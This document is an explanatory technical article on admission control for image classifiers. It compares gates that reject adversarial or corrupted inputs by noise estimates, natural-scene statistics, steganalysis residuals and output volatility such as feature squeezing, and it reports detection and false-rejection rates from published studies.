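# Input admission control for machine learning: rejecting inputs by volatility, noise level or structural similarity

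## What an input gate is and what it has to decide

An input gate is a check between a sensor and a machine-learning classifier. It accepts or refuses each sample before anyone uses the classifier's answer. Using such a gate is called admission control. Designers add a gate to keep out inputs altered by an attacker or damaged by noise, blur or bad transmission. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

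A gate has two parts. The score s(x) is a number computed for the input x, and the threshold t is a number that the designer fixes in advance. If the score rises with suspicion, the rule is:

accept x if s(x) ≤ t, refuse x if s(x) > t

Some gates reject low scores instead of high ones but otherwise work the same way. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a certainty score, so their system returns the classifier's answer when the score is at least t and "don't know" when it is lower.

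### One image, from camera to action

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a chain for landing aircraft. A camera photographs the approach. One check compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which GPS-like and inertial sensors would supply in flight, with the range of approaches the system was designed for. Another check computes the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of the four lies in the extreme tail of its values over the training images.

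A neural network looks for the runway and draws a box around it only after the image passes the earlier checks. A last check inspects the network's internal values, and if the box passes, it is used to calculate the aircraft's position. The network here is an object detector, which returns boxes as well as class labels, but the order is the same for a classifier. A refusal at any stage leaves the aircraft without a position from that image, so the position has to come from the next frame, another instrument or the pilot.

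### Three kinds of input

An adversarial example is an input that someone altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The best-known recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A classifier with weights θ has a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as its answer on image x gets further from the true label y. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the image:

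x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for every pixel value, positive where a small increase in that value would raise the loss and negative where it would lower it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an attack that uses only the signs of these entries. The attacker moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the result to the legal range, which is 0 to 255 for an ordinary 8-bit image. This requires only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

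Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain why such small changes matter. If the image has n values and the weights have average size m, changing each value by ε can shift the output by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.01 (an invented figure) and ε = 0.007, the output moves by about 10.5, although no value moves by more than 0.007. They used this ε to fool GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, and it matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image on that network's input scale.

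Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because its changes to the pixels push the classifier's output in different directions and cancel on average. So the size of a disturbance is not enough by itself to distinguish an attack from a grainy picture. The classifier's confidence is not enough either. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images (ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1), with an average confidence of 97.6%.

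A corrupted input is one that was damaged unintentionally. In their tests, Dario and colleagues simulated excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and Gaussian sensor noise, each at three strengths. An unusual legitimate input is genuine and undamaged but rare in the data the designer used to set the gate, such as a sharp, well-lit photograph of a cat with a coat that few cats have.

A gate may treat all three alike because its score measures how far an input lies from the usual, not the intent behind it. The research literature groups them similarly. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists unseen situations, adversarial examples and broken sensors together as reasons for what it calls novelty rejection. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes adversarial examples as a form of covariate shift,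 a change in how inputs look while their correct labels stay the same. This grouping is convenient because the designer need not know the attack beforehand. However, *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared seven detectors of unfamiliar inputs and found that none could refuse a large share of images from unknown classes without also refusing a large share of altered images that the classifier had classified correctly.

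### Counting the errors

Two rates describe how often a gate errs. The false rejection rate is the share of legitimate inputs it refuses, and the false acceptance rate is the share of adversarial inputs it lets through. The counts below are invented.

| Input | Accepted | Refused | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | False rejection: 5% |
| Adversarial | 30 | 170 | 200 | False acceptance: 15% |
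| Corrupted | 60 | 40 | 100 | Neither |

Lowering t moves inputs from the accepted column to the refused one in every row, so one error rate falls as the other rises. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, but the mix of refused inputs does. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, this gate refuses 4,995 legitimate inputs and 85 adversarial ones out of every 100,000 it receives.

The corrupted row has no error rate because the counts do not show which decisions were mistakes. The gate should reject a picture that noise has ruined, but rejecting a slightly grainy one that the classifier would read correctly is a mistake. Telling the two apart requires checking what the classifier would have answered.

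### Tampered with, or about to be misclassified?

Whether an input was tampered with and whether the classifier will get it wrong are different questions. Designers often confuse them, which is understandable because the answers nearly coincide for an ordinary classifier under a strong attack. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 95.36% of clean test images correctly, but only 0.22% after an attack that takes ten small gradient steps where FGSM takes one, so almost every tampered image was also misclassified.

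Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, breaks this link. The same network, trained that way, scored 82.67% on clean images and 53.58% on attacked ones. Suppose a gate that detects tampering perfectly receives 100 clean and 100 attacked images. It refuses all the attacked images, losing about 54 correct answers, and accepts all the clean ones, including about 17 that the network gets wrong. Pang and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a system should refuse inputs it will misclassify, whether or not anyone has attacked them.

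*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024. Under a standard set of four attacks, they classify 53.44% of images correctly on average, and the best model classifies 75.28% correctly. A perfect tampering detector in front of that model would discard about three correct answers for every wrong one. However, the adversarially trained models average only 87.49% on clean images, while the best conventionally trained model reaches 99.50%. If an operator keeps a conventional model for its accuracy, nearly every successful detection of a strong attack still prevents an error.

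With corrupted inputs, whether an input is unusual and whether the model will get it wrong can have different answers, even for conventional models. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with nothing to mark the point where the images stopped being normal. They also simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs in 54 test settings. Even when the unusual inputs belonged to classes the network had never learned, so that rejecting them was always right, the detector in most settings missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on ordinary images. With corrupted and attacked inputs, it missed more errors and also rejected many inputs that the network classified correctly.

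The runway system is an extreme case. Under the mildest Gaussian noise, the network was still right on about 68% of images, but the check on image properties refused 99.8% of them. Dario and colleagues accept this because such corruption is rare in practice. That is reasonable for a camera that fails occasionally, but much less so for one that is always slightly noisy. On the ordinary test images, the same check refused 4.1% of images on which the network was wrong and another 15.0% on which it was right.

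Researchers disagree about how much an input gate should reject. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that for noisy images, or images from a different hospital, users may prefer a model that handles them well over one that flags them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) answers that some changes leave the task ill-posed, and that the prediction should then be discarded. These positions apply to different images. A better classifier is the remedy if the image still contains enough information to determine the answer, but discarding the prediction is right when that information is missing, because no classifier can supply it.

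For most systems the harm comes from wrong answers, so misclassification is a better target than tampering. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones. Tampering still matters to an operator who wants to trace an attacker or close an account, since even a failed attempt is evidence. A designer who wants to detect both should measure both, because a gate that detects one well may not detect the other.

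### Gating, repairing and looking inside the classifier

A gate leaves the input unchanged and decides only whether to use the model's answer, whereas repair changes the input, for instance by removing noise, before the model processes it. Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, describe a system called MagNet that does both. It passes each image through a network trained to reproduce normal images. A large difference between the image and its reproduction suggests that the input is abnormal, and the classifier then uses the reproduction. They add that this kind of defence remains vulnerable to attack.

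Repairing every input instead of refusing some avoids false rejections. But it alters healthy images along with damaged ones, and when a repair fails, the system still produces an answer that looks like any other, so the failure is harder to notice than a refusal.

Other systems reject inputs based on the classifier's internal features, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) attached small classifiers to three layers of a network, combined their outputs, and rejected any sample for which no class scored above a threshold, which they set so that the system rejected 10% of samples when there was no attack. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained the classifier itself to output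 an extra class, NULL, for altered inputs. The first method requires access to the classifier's inner layers, and the second requires retraining the classifier. A gate in the narrower sense requires neither, so it can protect a classifier that its operator bought from someone else.

The quantity a gate measures determines whether the classifier has to run before the gate can decide. A noise gate needs only the image. A similarity gate compares the input with a second image, and it doesn't need the classifier either if that image comes from a store or is a cleaned copy of the input. With a volatility gate, the system classifies the image and several slightly disturbed copies of it, and holds back the answer until it has compared the outputs. If it uses eight copies, the classifier runs nine times for each decision.

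Hendrickx and colleagues compare these arrangements. A filter that works independently of the classifier fits in front of any model, saves computation on refused inputs, and shows why the system gave no answer. But it cannot learn from the classifier's mistakes, so it suits unfamiliar inputs and is little help with familiar ones that lie between two classes. A check that uses the classifier's output can catch those, provided the output indicates reasonably well how reliable the classifier is.

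### The designer's choices, in order

The designer first chooses whether to measure noise in the input, volatility of the output, or structural similarity to another image. This choice determines how much computation the gate needs and what kind of damage it can detect. The designer then chooses what to compare the measurement with. A noise or volatility gate needs a collection of legitimate inputs that shows which values are normal, and these inputs should come from the cameras and conditions of actual use. A similarity gate needs a reference image to compare with each input.

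The designer can choose a threshold only once those scores exist, and the choice depends on how many legitimate inputs the operator can tolerate losing. Someone must then decide what happens to a refused input. The system might take another picture or pass the case to a person. If neither is possible, a refusal may be as harmful as a wrong answer, and the designer has to reconsider the threshold.

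The last step is to test the gate on legitimate, corrupted and adversarial inputs that were not used to set it, and to record whether the classifier was right on each. Sotgiu and colleagues call results overly optimistic when the attacks were designed without knowledge of the gate, so the tests also need an adaptive attacker, who designs inputs both to pass the gate and to fool the classifier.

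## Measuring the noise in an input

A noise gate estimates how much fine-grained random variation an image contains and rejects the image if the estimate is too high. It has no clean copy to subtract, so it relies on the fact that neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours and subtracts the prediction, which removes most of the scene and leaves most of the noise. Some edges and texture also remain, and they cause many of the gate's errors.

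### Estimating the amount of noise

A standard estimator uses a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version and layers of finer and finer detail. In the simplest transform, the Haar wavelet, each block of two by two pixels gives one coefficient for the finest diagonal detail. If the block has values a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row, the coefficient is:

w = (a − b − c + d) / 2

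This is zero in a flat area, on a steady slope in brightness, and across a straight vertical or horizontal edge. Independent noise does not cancel in this way. If the noise in each pixel has standard deviation σ, so does w in a flat area. The estimate of σ is:

σ̂ = median(|w|) / 0.6745

Corners and texture produce some very large coefficients, which would inflate an average but barely move a median. Dividing the median by 0.6745 estimates the standard deviation of the noise, because half the values in a bell curve lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre. A median of 2 grey levels therefore gives an estimate of about 3.

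Total variation is cruder. It adds up the absolute differences between horizontal and vertical neighbours:

TV = Σ ( |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| )

In *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain*, Gao, Yu and colleagues compared the total variation of clean and attacked images. On photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, FGSM raised the average from 13,390 to 16,189, or 21%. The basic iterative method (BIM), which takes several small FGSM steps, raised it by only 8%. These averages cover many scenes, and a clean picture of gravel can easily have a higher total variation than an attacked picture of the sky. The measure therefore works best when the scenes are alike, as with a fixed camera.

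High-frequency energy comes from the Fourier transform X, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The score is the share of the energy in waves finer than a cutoff frequency k₀:

H = Σ over |k| > k₀ of |X(k)|² / Σ over all k of |X(k)|²

Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while independent noise spreads evenly across all frequencies, so noise is easiest to detect at high frequencies. But focus also affects H, so a slightly blurred photograph may have a lower H after an attack than a sharp, unattacked one.

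### Comparing an attack with sensor noise

The root-mean-square (RMS) size of a disturbance is the square root of its average squared change. For FGSM it equals the step size ε, or slightly less where clipping cuts a change short. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses this size in decibels, with higher numbers for cleaner images:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMS)

An FGSM change of 8 grey levels gives 20 · log₁₀(31.9), or about 30.1 dB. A change of 2 levels gives about 42.1 dB.

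In *RENOIR*, Anaya and Barbu (2014) measured real sensor noise in 120 dimly lit scenes, using two Canon cameras and a Xiaomi phone. They took a long exposure at low sensitivity (ISO 100), then one or two short exposures at high sensitivity, then another long exposure. The two long exposures show the same scene with independent noise, so half the variance of their difference is the noise variance of each. Subtracting that from the variance of the difference between a short and a long exposure leaves the noise variance of the short one.

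| Disturbance | Size (grey levels) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 levels | 2.0 | 42.1 |
| Canon T3i, long exposure | 2.6 | 40.4 |
| Canon S90, long exposure | 3.1 | 38.7 |
| Xiaomi Mi3, long exposure | 3.7 | 37.1 |
| FGSM, 8 levels | 8.0 | 30.1 |
| Canon T3i, short exposure | 11.7 | 27.4 |
| Canon S90, short exposure | 18.3 | 26.2 |
| Xiaomi Mi3, short exposure | 19.2 | 23.5 |

The camera rows are averages over scenes, so their two columns do not convert exactly into each other.

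The squares of independent disturbances add, so an 8-level attack on a photograph with 3 levels of noise gives a total of √(9 + 64), or about 8.5 levels. Anaya and Barbu found that noise in the long exposures reached about 5 levels at most, so a threshold of 6 would accept those photographs and reject the attacked one. It would also reject the average short exposure from all three cameras. Raising the threshold to 20 to accept the average dim phone picture would also accept the 8-level attack.

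No single threshold for these cameras can catch the 2-level attack, because it raises the T3i's noise from 2.6 to about 3.3 levels, which is still below the phone's noise without an attack. *Natural Image Noise Dataset* (2019) attributes this kind of difference to the small sensors and apertures of phones, which make their images noticeably noisy even at the lowest sensitivity.

A separate threshold for each camera and sensitivity setting would help, but not much in dim light. In the average short exposure from the S90, an 8-level attack raises the noise by 9%, from 18.3 to 19.9 levels. The estimator's error can be larger than that. Anaya and Barbu tested a wavelet-based method on a smooth background with no edges, and its estimates were about 40% too low in bright areas. They suspected that the noise in neighbouring pixels was correlated, and expected more difficulty in scenes with many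 edges or much texture. A constant error would cancel if the designer set the threshold with the same estimator, but this error varies with brightness.

The wavelet formula also overestimates the noise that the attack adds. On a flat grey area, an 8-level FGSM pattern with random signs gives coefficients of 0, ±8 and ±16. Their median size is 8, so the estimate is 8 / 0.6745, or 11.9. The divisor is meant for normally distributed noise, but this pattern has only two values.

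The noise estimate also depends on whether the gate measures the image before or after it is shrunk. Photographs from the S90 are 3,684 pixels wide, and many classifiers take images 224 pixels wide. Shrinking by averaging blocks of 16 by 16 pixels would cut independent noise from 18 levels to little more than 1, though correlated noise would fall by less. There would then be far less sensor noise to mask an 8-level change that an attacker makes after the shrinking. But shrinking also packs the scene's detail into fewer pixels, so more texture gets into the estimate.

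### Testing the shape of the variation

Natural scene statistics describe how pixel values in ordinary photographs vary together. A gate built on them can look for a pattern that is unusual even when its size is not. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, start by normalising each pixel:

x̂(i, j) = (x(i, j) − μ(i, j)) / (s(i, j) + c)

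Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation in a seven-by-seven-pixel window, weighted towards the centre, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The normalisation removes differences in local brightness and contrast, which makes a dark wall and a bright sky easier to compare. For a clean photograph, the histogram of x̂ is close to a bell curve. In the paper's example, attacked versions of the photograph gave visibly different histograms.

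To turn the histogram into numbers, they fit a generalised Gaussian, a curve proportional to exp(−(|x̂| / α)^β). A shape value β of 2 gives the bell curve, and lower values give a sharper peak and longer tails. The shape and variance of the fitted curve are the first two features. They then multiply each normalised pixel by its neighbour in four directions: horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to deviate in the same direction, so these products tend to be positive, and independent noise weakens this tendency. They fit each of the four sets of products with a curve that can have a different width on each side. Each curve adds four features, its mean, shape, left variance and right variance, for a total of 2 + 4 × 4 = 18 features per image.

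A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, then labels the image clean or attacked. Kherchouche and colleagues trained it separately for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. Each time they used 1,000 clean images and 1,000 altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps like BIM but usually starts from a random point. They tested it on FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which balances keeping the change small against fooling the classifier it targets. Half the test images were clean and half were successful attacks.

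The detector caught every attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet it caught all the FGSM and PGD images and 98% of the CW images. It wrongly flagged 1.9% of clean images on MNIST, 2.0% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Repairing what the detector flags

Kherchouche and colleagues remove noise from flagged images and then pass them to the classifier, rather than rejecting them. Images that look clean go straight through. A false alarm therefore blurs the image somewhat, but the classifier still returns an answer.

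Their denoiser is BM3D, a filter that predates deep learning. It stacks similar patches from around the image and applies a transform to the stack. Detail that the patches share produces large coefficients, and noise produces small ones. The filter sets every coefficient below a threshold λ to zero, reverses the transform, and refines the result in a second pass. λ must be high enough to remove the attack but low enough to keep the details that the classifier needs.

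A small neural network chooses λ for each image, with a separate value for each colour channel. For its training, 10,000 PGD images of varying strength were each cleaned with values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. Of the values that restored the correct classification, the training target was the one whose cleaned image had the highest SSIM, a score of structural similarity, with the original. The network learned to predict this value from the attacked image alone, so the system needs originals only during training.

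Against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the defence, the whole system classified 94.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 98.5% for the classifier on clean images. Under the highest-confidence CW attack, it classified 75.8% correctly. Another PGD attack allowed for the denoiser by computing gradients as though the denoiser left the image unchanged. After 1,000 steps of this attack, accuracy was 69.6% on CIFAR-10 and 34.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. The paper describes no attack that also tries to get past the detector.

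### A weaker result on retesting

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that shares two authors with the original work, did not reproduce the detection figures. It retested a detector with the same 18 features, using different classifiers and a wider range of attacks. The table compares the results for attacks of about 8 grey levels.

| Dataset and attack | Original: attacks caught | Original: false alarms | Retest: attacks caught | Retest: false alarms |
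|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 100% | 2.0% | 87.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 100% | 2.0% | 57.1% | 6.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM | 100% | 2.3% | 83.7% | 21.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PGD | 100% | 2.3% | 58.2% | 21.8% |

The retested detector caught 47.9% on average across all 18 attacks on CIFAR-10 that used knowledge of the classifier. Part of the gap may come from its training, which used PGD images with strengths from 8 to about 128 grey levels. A decision boundary fitted to such strong attacks may leave fainter ones on the clean side. FGSM is easier to catch than PGD at the same limit, probably because it moves nearly every value by the full 8 levels, while PGD leaves many values short of the limit.

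The review attributes the high false-alarm rate on Tiny-ImageNet to the dataset's many noisy images. The original result therefore shows that these features can separate clean from attacked images when the training and test attacks are similar in strength. It does not reliably predict how well they will work on new attacks or a new collection of photographs.

### Filters from the search for hidden messages

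Steganalysis is the detection of messages that someone has hidden in an image, often by changing many pixel values very slightly. Its filters suit adversarial examples because the problem is similar. Each filter predicts a pixel from its neighbours and keeps the difference, called the residual. A simple one works along a row:

r = (left + right) / 2 − centre

For neighbouring pixels with values of 100, 102 and 104, the residual is zero. If an attack changes them to 108, 94 and 112, the residual is 110 − 94 = 16, twice the change of 8 made to each pixel.

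The steganalysis rich model uses 30 basic filters, rounds and clips their outputs (called residuals), and counts how often particular residual values occur next to each other. Gao and colleagues kept three of the filters and trained a neural network on the filtered images, using PGD attacks of 8 levels. They also trained a second network on the ordinary colour images, and a detector that combines both networks.

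The filters helped most with weak attacks. On ImageNet photographs with 2-level FGSM changes, the network given only residuals detected 80% of attacked images, while the network given only colours detected 32%. The residual network's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.819. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. With 8-level changes, the residual network detected 92% of attacked images, with an AUC of 0.957.

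Gao and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for these results. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, the results would imply false alarms on about 33% of clean images at 2 levels and 16% at 8 levels. The true rates may differ, but the 80% figure doesn't show how well a usable gate would perform.

The results also depended on the attacks. When the attacker used a different network, InceptionNetV3, to make the 8-level FGSM images, the share caught fell from 92% to 66%. Training the residual network on BIM images instead of PGD images gave an AUC between 0.50 and 0.54 for every attack, including BIM itself. The filters make faint changes easier to see, but the network still has to learn from particular attacks which residuals are suspicious.

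### Attacks on segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, for example to show a robot where the floor ends. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (March 2026), Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu proposed using statistical metrics to detect attacks on it. They measured the damage by mean intersection over union. For each class, this score divides the area where the output and the correct answer overlap by the area that either covers, and the results are averaged over classes. FGSM reduced the score from 1.00 to 0.48 at a strength of 0.02 and to 0.10 at a strength of 0.10. The share of correctly labelled pixels fell less, to 78% and then 49%, because some classes disappeared from the output.

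The study shows that segmentation needs protection, but gives too little evidence to tell whether its detection metrics provide it. It lists three metrics: the model's confidence, the entropy of its scores for the classes it did not choose, and how close the image's internal features are to those of known examples. All three measure the model's response to the image, not noise in the image itself. Sharawy and colleagues say their method distinguishes clean from attacked images, but they report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

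*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (June 2026) does plot detection against false alarms for FGSM attacks on street scenes, at strengths of 1, 4 and 16. But its method also relies on the model's output, which it encodes to make disturbances easier to notice. Neither study tests whether an input noise estimate can protect a segmentation model.

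### Noise as a predictor of mistakes

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the strength of the useful part of an image with the strength of the rest. In the master's thesis *Signal to Noise Dynamics and Feature Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fiorentinos examined whether this ratio predicts accuracy on brain scans, treating the tumour as signal and its surroundings as background. At each layer of several networks, Fiorentinos computed the ratio and trained a simple classifier on the layer's values to see how well they separated the classes.

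In VGG16 and VGG19, which pass information straight from one layer to the next, accuracy followed the ratio. ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which also let features skip layers, stayed accurate while the ratio fell or fluctuated. Fiorentinos concluded that the ratio alone does not reliably predict performance. The ratios were measured inside the networks, so this is only indirect evidence about a gate that uses only the image.

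More direct evidence comes from Dario and colleagues' image check, which refused nearly all mildly noisy runway images, although the network was right on most of them. Attacks can do the opposite, making a network wrong while adding little noise. One PGD variant in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* limits the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares) to 0.5, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is an RMS size of at most 2.3 grey levels, less than the average noise in the T3i's long exposures. The attack left the classifier right on only 5.5% of images, and the detector with 18 features caught 13.7% of the attacks.

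A designer can still use a noise estimate to predict one model's mistakes on one kind of corruption, if they have measured how accuracy falls as that corruption increases. The same approach does not work for adversarial attacks and sensor noise together, because whether a change causes a mistake depends on its direction as well as its size.

### Changes that add little noise, and noise that is no attack

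Smooth changes can get past these estimators. Suppose an attacker adds vertical bands that brighten and darken the picture by up to 8 grey levels, repeating every 64 pixels. Every row of this pattern is the same, so it adds zero to every diagonal wavelet coefficient. Its horizontal neighbours differ by about half a grey level on average, compared with 8 for an FGSM pattern with random signs. An attacker can search for smooth patterns that fool a classifier, though bands this simple may not.

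An attacker can also avoid adding noise by moving the picture's contents. *EGRNet* (2026), a study of segmentation for street scenes, notes that attacks using rotation or translation are harder for conventional pixel-level defences to detect. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, such an attack reduced a digit classifier's accuracy from 98.7% to 22.0%, and the detector with 18 features caught 12.3% of the altered digits. The detector caught almost none of the images from an attack that changes only a few pixels, possibly because such small changes have too little effect on statistics computed over the whole image.

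A gate that measures noise can also reject harmless images. Fabric, grass and gravel vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does. Film grain is fine random variation, so a gate that measures only the amount of noise cannot distinguish it from an attack of the same size. JPEG compression discards much of the finest detail in each block of eight by eight pixels. This can remove sensor noise and part of an attack, but it also leaves small steps at the block borders and ripples beside sharp edges, which some estimators count as noise.

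*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* suggests training the detector with noisy images labelled as clean. The detector should then reject fewer dim or grainy photographs, but it will also accept more of the variation that can conceal a weak attack.

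## Measuring volatility in the classifier's output

A volatility gate alters the input slightly, runs the classifier again, and rejects the input if the output changes too much. A noise gate, by contrast, uses only the image.

The method relies on the tendency of attacked images to lie close to the boundary between two classes. They end up there because an attacker who wants a small change usually stops soon after the classifier's answer becomes wrong. A slight disturbance can then push the image back across the boundary. Most ordinary photographs lie further from any boundary, so the same disturbance hardly changes the output.

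### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) built a gate from simple image filters, which they call squeezers. One reduces colour depth. For pixel values from 0 to 1 and a depth of i bits, it multiplies each value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. At one bit, every value becomes 0 or 1. Another replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, and a third averages similar patches from a wider area of the image.

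Different squeezers undo different attacks. On MNIST, an attack that moves every pixel value by up to 0.3 has little effect on the one-bit image, because dark pixels (below 0.2) and bright ones (0.8 or more) stay on the same side of the 0.5 cutoff. Rounding to one bit does not undo an attack that turns a few black pixels white, but a median filter removes isolated pixels.

The classifier processes the original image x and every squeezed copy x′. Each output is a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. The score is the largest L1 distance between the original output and a squeezed one:

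s(x) = max over copies x′ of Σ over classes c of |p_c(x) − p_c(x′)|

The L1 distance between two outputs is twice the total probability that moves between classes, because any probability that some classes lose goes to others. It ranges from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different class each time.

Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) for cat, dog and fox, and (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) after median smoothing. These numbers are invented. The distance is:

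|0.90 − 0.15| + |0.07 − 0.80| + |0.03 − 0.05| = 0.75 + 0.73 + 0.02 = 1.50

Three quarters of the probability has moved, nearly all of it from cat to dog. If smoothing had changed the output only to (0.84, 0.12, 0.04), the distance would be 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.12.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only the legitimate images in half of their sample, choosing a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. They then tested the gate on the other half. The table gives the results for the best combination of squeezers on each dataset.

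| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Successful attacks caught | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, median, similar patches | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, median, similar patches | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

Each attack was tested on only about 50 images. The combinations were also the ones that caught the most attacks, so the results are probably slightly inflated. None of the attacks in the table used knowledge of the gate, and attackers who have that knowledge do better.

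The thresholds reflect how much the squeezers damage legitimate images. On MNIST, the gate refuses an image if only 0.15% of the probability moves. Such a low threshold is workable because the classifier is 99.4% confident on average and simple filters barely change its output on black-and-white digits. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing alone cuts accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%, so the gate must let up to 57% of the probability move before refusing an image. One-bit colour would be useless on CIFAR-10, because keeping false rejections near 5% would require a threshold of 1.9997, at which the gate catches 1.3% of attacks.

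A stricter limit on false rejections lets more attacks through. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false rejection rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, to match a rival method, the share of successful attacks they caught fell to 61.9%.

The gate did worst on the simplest attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught 21% of successful FGSM images and 55% of successful BIM images, but at least 98% of those from every version of the CW attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM are harder to catch because they make larger changes, but their measurements don't fully support this. One CW variant changed CIFAR-10 images more than BIM, both in the largest change to any pixel value (0.012 against 0.008) and in the total length of the change (0.446 against 0.368), yet the gate caught 98% of its images.

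Another possible explanation is how far each attack pushes the image past the decision boundary. CW looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, while FGSM and BIM make the largest change they are allowed even when a smaller one would work. This can push an image so far into the wrong class that a squeezer does not return it to the correct one.

### Following one class through a low-pass filter

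A low-pass filter removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes. Dang and Matsui (2019), in *Automated Detection System for Adversarial Examples with High-Frequency Noises Sieve*, compared each image with copies that had passed through such a filter, but looked at only one class. If c is the most probable class for the original, the score is the drop in its probability:

s(x) = p_c(x) − min over copies x′ of p_c(x′)

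Dang and Matsui tested Gaussian filters, which take a weighted average around each pixel, and median filters. The copies come from filters with 3×3 and 5×5 pixel windows, and the gate uses whichever copy lowers the probability more.

The MNIST test used 200 images of the digit 0, each altered nine times, once towards each of the other digits. With a threshold of 0.1, the Gaussian version detected 1,799 of the 1,800 attacks and rejected 2 of the 200 clean images, a false rejection rate of 1%. The median version detected 1,796 attacks and rejected 5 clean images.

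The ImageNet test used 1,000 clean photographs and 2,000 altered to make the classifier label them ostriches, with a threshold of 0.92. The median version caught every attack but rejected 12.5% of the clean photographs. The Gaussian version caught 99.7% of the attacks. Its false rejection rate is unclear because the reported counts for clean photographs, 995 accepted and 45 rejected, add up to 1,040 instead of 1,000. The rate is 0.5% if the accepted count is correct, or 4.5% if the rejected count is.

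These detection rates are higher than those of feature squeezing, but the tests were narrower. All the clean digits were zeros, and all the attacked photographs had the same target. The attacks, even the one labelled FGSM, took hundreds of small steps towards that target, so the tests did not include the single-step attack that feature squeezing often missed.

The threshold of 0.92 creates a larger problem. A probability cannot fall by more than its starting value, so the gate accepts every image whose top class starts at 0.92 or less, regardless of the filter's effect. In the cat example above, the drop is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. This gate would accept the image, while feature squeezing's ImageNet threshold would reject it. Dang and Matsui show an attacked oscilloscope that the classifier called an ostrich with 100% confidence, so the drop could exceed 0.92. But the successful FGSM images that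 Xu and colleagues made for ImageNet had an average confidence of only 64%, and the gate would accept many of them.

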